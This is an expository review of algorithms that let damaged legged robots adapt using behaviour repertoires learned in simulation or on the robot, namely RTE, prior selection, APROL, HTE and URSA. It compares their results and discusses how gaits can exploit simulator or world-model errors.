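The robot has 1,500 actions available at every step, which makes too many sequences to try them all, so the algorithm first finds a rough route on a grid. Whenever the search needs a new action, it samples 100 from the repertoire and takes the one whose corrected displacement best matches the direction of that route. Even so, after each three-second walk, the robot could stand still for most of a minute while the algorithm chose the next action.

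### One misleading action in the loop

Suppose the target is two metres straight ahead. In simulation, action F moves the robot 40 cm forwards without turning it, so the planner picks F. The real robot ends up 10 cm ahead and 30 cm to the right of where it started, and has turned 60 degrees to the right.

The Gaussian processes now correct F and any action with a similar simulated endpoint. With the team's settings for the hexapod, the correlation between two actions is 0.37 if their simulated endpoints are 12 cm apart and only 0.02 at 24 cm. If we ignore measurement noise, three of the predictions look like this:

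| Action | Simulated displacement | Correlation with F | Corrected prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| F (tried) | 40 cm forwards | 1 | 10 cm forwards, 30 cm right, turns 60° right |
| G | 46 cm forwards | 0.78 | 23 cm forwards, 23 cm right, turns 48° right |
| H | 32 cm forwards, 24 cm left, turns 74° left | 0.01 | Almost unchanged |

The robot is now facing away from the target, and H would turn it back. If H works as predicted, the robot will end up about 47 cm closer to the target's end of the room than where it began, and will face within three degrees of the target.

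F is still in the repertoire. If the robot later walks along a wall on its right, the planner will avoid F, even though F went safely straight ahead in simulation. If the next target is to the right, F may be one of the best actions available. The transferability approach would give F a disparity of about 42 cm and probably reject it. Keeping F is clearly better for a robot that only needs to reach its target.

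This works only if F does roughly the same thing each time. In the team's formula, uncertainty depends on which actions the robot has tried, not on how widely their results varied. If F is an unstable gait that ends somewhere different on every trial, its estimated uncertainty will still fall with each one. The planner could then choose F to move the robot close to a wall, even though F is less predictable than the model estimates.

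As with Intelligent Trial and Error, a correction can spread to actions that work on the real robot and miss related exploits. Similarity here depends only on where an action ends up in simulation, so the model halves its prediction for G even if G covers 46 cm on the real robot. It also leaves the simulated prediction unchanged for an action that exploits the same error as F while walking backwards.

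The robot also still has to try an exploit to discover it. It has some protection near obstacles, because uncertainty about any untried action raises the planner's estimate of the collision risk. In open space, the robot is likely to try the exploit and learn from the result.

### Wheeled robot and simulated hexapod

Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues compared RTE with two alternatives. The first used the same repertoire and planner but never corrected the simulated displacements. The second, GP-TEXPLORE, was their adaptation of TEXPLORE, an earlier algorithm that also plans by tree search while learning how the robot moves. GP-TEXPLORE had no repertoire, so it had to learn the effects of the controller's parameters from scratch.

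Their simplest test used a simulated two-wheeled robot with one wheel turning at half the commanded speed. The robot had to reach 30 targets in turn, and the team ran the test 50 times. They calculated the share of ability recovered by dividing the intact robot's average number of actions per target by the damaged robot's.

| Method | Actions per target | Share of ability recovered |
|---|---|---|
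| Intact robot | 14.1 | – |
| RTE | 22.3 | 63% |
| GP-TEXPLORE | 26.0 | 54% |
| Repertoire without corrections | 32.1 | 44% |

The wheeled robot is an easy case for learning. Its controller has only two parameters, which is why GP-TEXPLORE did fairly well without a repertoire. The team also let corrections spread across actions much more widely than on the hexapod, so the result of trying one action strongly influenced the model's predictions for most of the others. This suits a slow wheel, which affects nearly every movement in a similar way.

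The simulated hexapod had a harder task. It had to reach 30 targets, each 3.5 metres from the last. The team tested three kinds of damage on both flat and rough ground, and ran each combination 50 times with each of the two repertoires. The table gives the share of ability recovered, with a slash between the figures for the two repertoires.

| Damage | RTE, flat | No corrections, flat | RTE, rough | No corrections, rough |
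|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle leg shortened | 78% / 78% | 67% / 64% | 74% / 80% | 65% / 68% |
| Back leg shortened | 75% / 61% | 63% / 50% | 74% / 59% | 68% / 51% |
| Back leg shortened, middle leg missing | 58% / 61% | 44% / 38% | 52% / 61% | 44% / 40% |

RTE did better in all 12 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. Most of the recovered ability was available without learning, because the planner replans from the robot's actual position after each action, so a robot that keeps missing by a little can still reach its target.

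The choice of repertoire also mattered. With a shortened back leg on flat ground, RTE recovered 75% using one repertoire and 61% using the other, although the same algorithm had produced both in the same simulator. The team suggests that the two searches may have converged on different families of gaits, or that one repertoire was too closely adapted to flat ground.

GP-TEXPLORE never reached a target on the hexapod, even with around 600 actions in total. Its controller had 36 parameters, and the early, almost random settings hardly moved the robot. The planner then tended to repeat settings it had already tried, since there was no evidence in its data that others would work.

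The hexapod's repertoire evolved in the same physics engine used for these tests, so the corrections had to compensate only for the damage and the rough ground, not for simulator exploits.

### The physical hexapod

The team removed the real robot's right middle leg and used the first repertoire in two arenas, one with an obstacle in the middle. The robot had to reach ten targets in one arena and five in the other, each about 2.8 metres from the last. The team ran each method five times per arena and tracked the robot with a motion-capture system.

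| Arena | RTE, median actions per target | No corrections, median actions per target |
|---|---|---|
| Ten targets | 13 | 28 |
| Five targets | 18 | 25 |

Both differences were statistically significant. Without corrections, the robot tended to get stuck against the obstacle and struggled to get away from it.

Corrections seem to have helped more here than in simulation. The uncorrected robot needed 1.4 to 2.2 times as many actions as the corrected one, compared with 1.0 to 1.6 times in simulation. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues attribute this to the real robot having to make up for the reality gap as well as the damage. That is probably right, but the simulated hexapod never lost a middle leg without also having a shortened back leg, so the two sets of tests do not match. Running the intact robot through the same arenas would have shown how much of the difficulty came from the reality gap.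 It would also have let the team calculate the share of ability recovered on the real robot, which they report only for simulation.

The planner needs the positions of the robot and all the obstacles. It also assumes that an action has the same effect wherever the robot runs it, which is roughly true of a hexapod that stops between actions on a uniform floor. The Gaussian processes slow down as data accumulate, which limits the robot to a few hundred actions.

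Like Intelligent Trial and Error, RTE can choose only from stored actions, which Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues consider its main limitation. They suggest using the collected data to update the simulator periodically, perhaps once a day, and then making a new repertoire. This would help with exploits because a corrected simulator would stop producing them, whereas RTE only corrects its predictions for exploits it has already encountered.

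### Choosing among several repertoires

RTE starts with one repertoire. If most of its actions depend on a leg that has broken, the robot has few usable ones left. One solution is to prepare repertoires for several situations, such as different broken legs or floors, and let the robot find out which one fits.

Pautrat, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2017), in *Bayesian Optimization with Automatic Prior Selection for Data-Efficient Direct Policy Search*, did this for a robot that starts again after each trial. Each repertoire serves as the prior for its own Gaussian process. Early trials usually go badly, so choosing whichever repertoire best predicted the trials so far would favour one in which everything goes badly, and the robot would learn nothing useful from it.

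Their rule, called Most Likely Expected Improvement, therefore chooses the gait with the highest value of

expected improvement × likelihood of the results so far under that repertoire

For example, after a few poor trials, the best gait in each of three repertoires might look like this:

| Repertoire made for | Relative likelihood | Expected improvement | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard stairs | 0.9 | 0.01 m | 0.009 |
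| Missing rear leg | 0.4 | 0.10 m | 0.040 |
| Intact robot | 0.01 | 0.50 m | 0.005 |

The robot tries the gait from the missing-leg repertoire. The stairs repertoire fits the poor results best but offers almost no improvement, while the intact repertoire predicts a large improvement but its predictions have been inaccurate.

On a simulated hexapod climbing stairs, this rule beat both choosing a repertoire at random and using a single repertoire made for exactly the right stairs. Pautrat and colleagues attribute the second result to the rule being able to choose from five repertoires made for those stairs, some better than others. Having several repertoires for the same situation matters for exploits because separate searches in the same simulator can end on different gaits. If one repertoire relies heavily on an exploit, its predictions will fail and its likelihood will fall, even if it was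 made for the right situation.

For the real hexapod, the team had 105 repertoires, 15 for the intact robot and 15 for the loss of each leg. Each repertoire took 24 hours to make on a 16-core computer, so one such machine would have needed 105 days to make them all. The team ran ten trials of ten seconds and repeated each experiment five times. When the robot had lost a rear leg, a case the repertoires covered, it clearly found better gaits with them than with a single repertoire for the intact robot.

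It also did better when the team shortened a rear leg, which none of the repertoires covered. They think the robot borrowed from repertoires made for other kinds of damage. But in simulation, when two legs were shortened and again no repertoire matched, the rule did only as well as a single repertoire made for the intact robot.

Kaushik, Desreumaux and Mouret (2019) applied the idea to reset-free learning in *Adaptive Prior Selection for Repertoire-based Online Adaptation in Robotics*. Their algorithm, APROL, splits the route into short stages. At each stage, it compares actions from all the repertoires by multiplying each action's probability of reaching the end of the stage by a weight for its repertoire.

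A repertoire's weight depends on how closely its actions have matched reality, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. APROL adds a bonus for repertoires that the robot has rarely used, since one bad result could be bad luck. Suppose nine of the last ten actions came from repertoire X, with an average score of 0.7, and one came from Y, with a score of 0.6. With a moderate bonus setting, the totals might be 0.80 for X and 0.90 for Y, so the robot would be more likely to try Y again.

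To save time, Kaushik and colleagues suggest considering only actions whose simulated displacement is close to the one the robot needs, though they warn that too narrow a selection may make the algorithm perform worse. This restriction can exclude useful actions. Action F goes straight ahead in simulation, so APROL would not consider it when the robot needs to go right, even after learning that F moves the real robot right.

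Their hexapod had 57 repertoires, covering combinations of leg damage with friction coefficients of 0.6, 1.0 and 5.0. Varying the friction deals with one kind of exploit. A gait that needs the grip of the highest setting will fall short on an ordinary floor, so APROL will give its repertoire less weight and turn to repertoires made with less friction. But all 57 came from one physics engine, so an error in how it models contact could affect every one.

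In 40 simulated runs, APROL reached its goals in fewer steps than RTE with a randomly chosen repertoire, and did about as well as a version given a repertoire close to the true situation. In each run, the team left out the repertoire that exactly matched the situation. When a simulated robot arm pushed objects of unknown shape, APROL again outperformed methods with a single repertoire. For a bar-shaped object, it also beat a version that chose among repertoires but did not correct them, which suggests that choosing a suitable repertoire is not always enough.

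On the real hexapod, with one leg blocked and a wooden box in the way, all eight runs reached the goal within 30 steps. Kaushik and colleagues report that the robot recovered up to 88% of its ability, judging by the time it took. The intact robot had only the repertoire made for an intact body, while the damaged one could use 57 repertoires, so part of the 88% may come from better repertoires rather than from recovery. The team did not run RTE on the real robot for comparison.

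They also note that even the repertoire made for the exact damage gave very different results in simulation and on the real robot. Knowing which leg is broken therefore does not remove the reality gap, and the corrections are still needed.

Kaushik and colleagues expect that APROL may do no better than a single repertoire when no repertoire is close to the real situation. Adding repertoires makes a close match more likely, but the robot then needs more actions to find out which one to rely on.

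### Several ways to make the same movement

Another weakness of RTE is that it stores only one action for each endpoint. If the stored action for turning left exploits the simulator, the robot has to accept whatever movement that action produces in reality, or combine other actions to make the turn. In *Online Damage Recovery for Physical Robots with Hierarchical Quality-Diversity*, Allard, Smith and colleagues (2022) give the robot several ways to make each movement by building the repertoire in layers.

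The bottom layer stores one-second movements of a single leg. The middle layer combines six of them, one per leg, to make the whole robot step in some direction for one second. The top layer chains three of those steps into a three-second movement. The upper two layers refer to movements in the layer below by what they achieve, so the robot can replace one step with another that goes to the same place.

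The middle layer also records which legs are on the ground for more than 30% of the time, which gives 64 possible patterns. The robot might move 40 cm to the left using all six legs, or with the right middle leg held up. The algorithm, Hierarchical Trial and Error (HTE), uses RTE to decide where to go. It then picks the leg pattern it predicts will bring the real displacement closest to the simulated one, learning from the errors of earlier actions. This is much like the transferability approach, except that the robot looks for agreement between simulation and reality separately for each kind of movement, and while it is working.

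Allard and colleagues tested the method in a maze, first in simulation with seven kinds of damage and then on a real hexapod without its right middle leg. On the robot, they ran each method four times with each of four repertoires. They included two versions of RTE, one whose repertoire sorted actions only by endpoint and one whose repertoire also sorted them by foot contacts. The table gives the median number of actions needed to get through the maze.

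| Method | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| HTE | 24 | 26 |
| RTE, sorted by endpoint | 28 | 53 |
| RTE, sorted by endpoint and foot contacts | 32 | 46 |
| APROL | 39 | Close to 46 |

The ranking of the two RTE versions reversed between simulation and reality. The simpler version was faster in simulation, but the real robot had trouble turning left with it. The version sorted by foot contacts had more alternatives, but planning with so many actions made it by far the slowest in total time. The simulation and real-robot columns cover different damage, so the reality gap does not fully explain the reversal.

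APROL may have been at a disadvantage, because Allard and colleagues gave it 21 repertoires, all made with the same friction, instead of 57, and used a different planner.

Having several leg patterns seems to have mattered more than choosing carefully between them. When HTE picked patterns at random, it needed a median of 32 actions on the real robot, compared with 26 for learned choices, a difference that was not significant. Allard and colleagues point out that a random pattern has a 50% chance of being correct for the missing leg. In simulation, a version given information about the damage in advance needed 19 actions, so the learned choices fell somewhat short of the best possible.

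The results still depended partly on chance in the original search. The endpoint version of RTE needed a median of 28 actions with one of its four repertoires, but more than 50 with each of the others. HTE needed fewer than 28 with three of its repertoires and more with the fourth. Allard and colleagues attribute such differences to how much the stored gaits rely on the missing leg. Heavy reliance on simulator errors would have the same effect.

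When no stored leg pattern works, HTE cannot create a new one. The designer also has to decide what each layer should store, and a bottom layer with too few leg movements limits the layers above it.

### Repertoires learned on the robot itself

All these methods start with gaits from a fixed simulator. Learning the repertoire on the robot removes that simulator, but the robot then has to learn from far fewer trials and protect itself as it learns.

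In *Quality-Diversity Optimisation on a Physical Robot Through Dynamics-Aware and Reset-Free Learning*, Smith, Janmohamed and colleagues (2023) report that a real four-legged robot with 12 joints learned a repertoire in two hours without human supervision. The robot built a model of its own movement from its trials and used the model to predict what new controllers would do, so it had to run fewer of them. When the robot left a safe zone, a separate recovery controller walked it back.

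In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) collected five hours of data on a Unitree A1, a commercial four-legged robot. Their method, Unsupervised Real-world Skill Acquisition (URSA), trains one neural network to produce a behaviour from a description of it, called a skill, instead of storing thousands of separate controllers. The repertoire is a list of 4,096 such descriptions taken from what the robot has done.

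In the main experiment, a second network learned the descriptions by compressing the robot's joint angles and body height into two numbers. The designer didn't specify what these numbers should measure, but still had to choose the network's inputs. Grillotti and colleagues warn that leaving out the rear-leg joint angles, for example, would probably produce less varied rear-leg movements and make it harder to cope with damage to those legs.

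URSA trains the controller mostly in a world model, which is a network that learns from the robot's data to predict what will happen next. The controller practises on these imagined movements while the robot continues to collect real ones. For each skill, it tries to

maximise expected reward, while keeping the average behaviour close to the skill and the predicted safety cost at or below zero

The reward favours stable forward movement. The safety cost depends on a set of safe states that the team defined by hand, in practice those where the robot is upright. When the predicted cost is too high, training puts more weight on safety and less on speed. URSA also never adds an unsafe state to the repertoire. These measures discourage falls but cannot prevent them all, since the robot has to learn which movements make it fall.

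The team then damaged the robot and let Intelligent Trial and Error choose among the learned skills. URSA did better than the other methods in three of five damage cases on the real robot and five of nine in simulation. The real-robot results are preliminary because they come from only two independent runs. In simulation, when whole legs failed, a method that had learned just eight skills often did better, perhaps because it required all of them to be nearly as good as the best. Grillotti and colleagues attribute part of URSA's weakness to its use of one network for all its skills. Many of the skills share similar gaits, so losing one leg can spoil many of them at once.

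Some skills barely moved the robot, and others made it drift sideways when it should have gone straight. A person also had to bring the robot back whenever it left the arena, so the training was not completely reset-free.

A repertoire can contain misleading entries even without a physics engine. URSA adds descriptions of single moments, but a skill is supposed to describe average behaviour over time. In an experiment where the descriptions were forward and turning speeds, the robot followed commands less accurately at higher speeds. Grillotti and colleagues think it could reach some of these speeds for an instant but not maintain them. If the robot lurches forwards at 1 m/s for a fraction of a second, the repertoire may gain a "1 m/s" skill that no gait can sustain.

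URSA's update rule for a full repertoire probably helps such entries survive. After adding a description, URSA removes the one closest to its nearest neighbour, so an isolated description at the edge tends to stay. Cully and Mouret's repertoire had a similar weakness, since its exploits collected where ordinary gaits could not reach.

The controller could exploit the learned world model just as it could exploit a simulator. If the model wrongly predicts a high reward for an unusual leg movement, training in the model will push the controller towards that movement. Mouret and colleagues raised the same objection to fitness models built from a few robot trials. The safety check has the same weakness, because the controller learns to avoid falls the model predicts, and the model may be wrong about a movement the robot has never made.

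The robot keeps running the current controller and adding the results to the model's training data. These results should correct a false prediction once the robot acts on it, whereas a fixed simulator would keep rewarding the same exploit for millions of trials. The average reward on the real robot rose during training, so the controller did not improve only in the model's predictions.

That average could still hide individual skills that work only in the model. The robot switched to a new skill every 250 steps, or 12.5 seconds at 20 steps per second, so five hours allowed about 1,440 attempts for a repertoire of 4,096 descriptions. Many descriptions are close together, and one attempt provides evidence about several, but the robot may never have tried the more isolated ones. The main results compare real rewards between methods, but not imagined and real rewards for the same skill. That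 second comparison, especially for skills at the edge of the repertoire, would show how often the controller exploits its own model.
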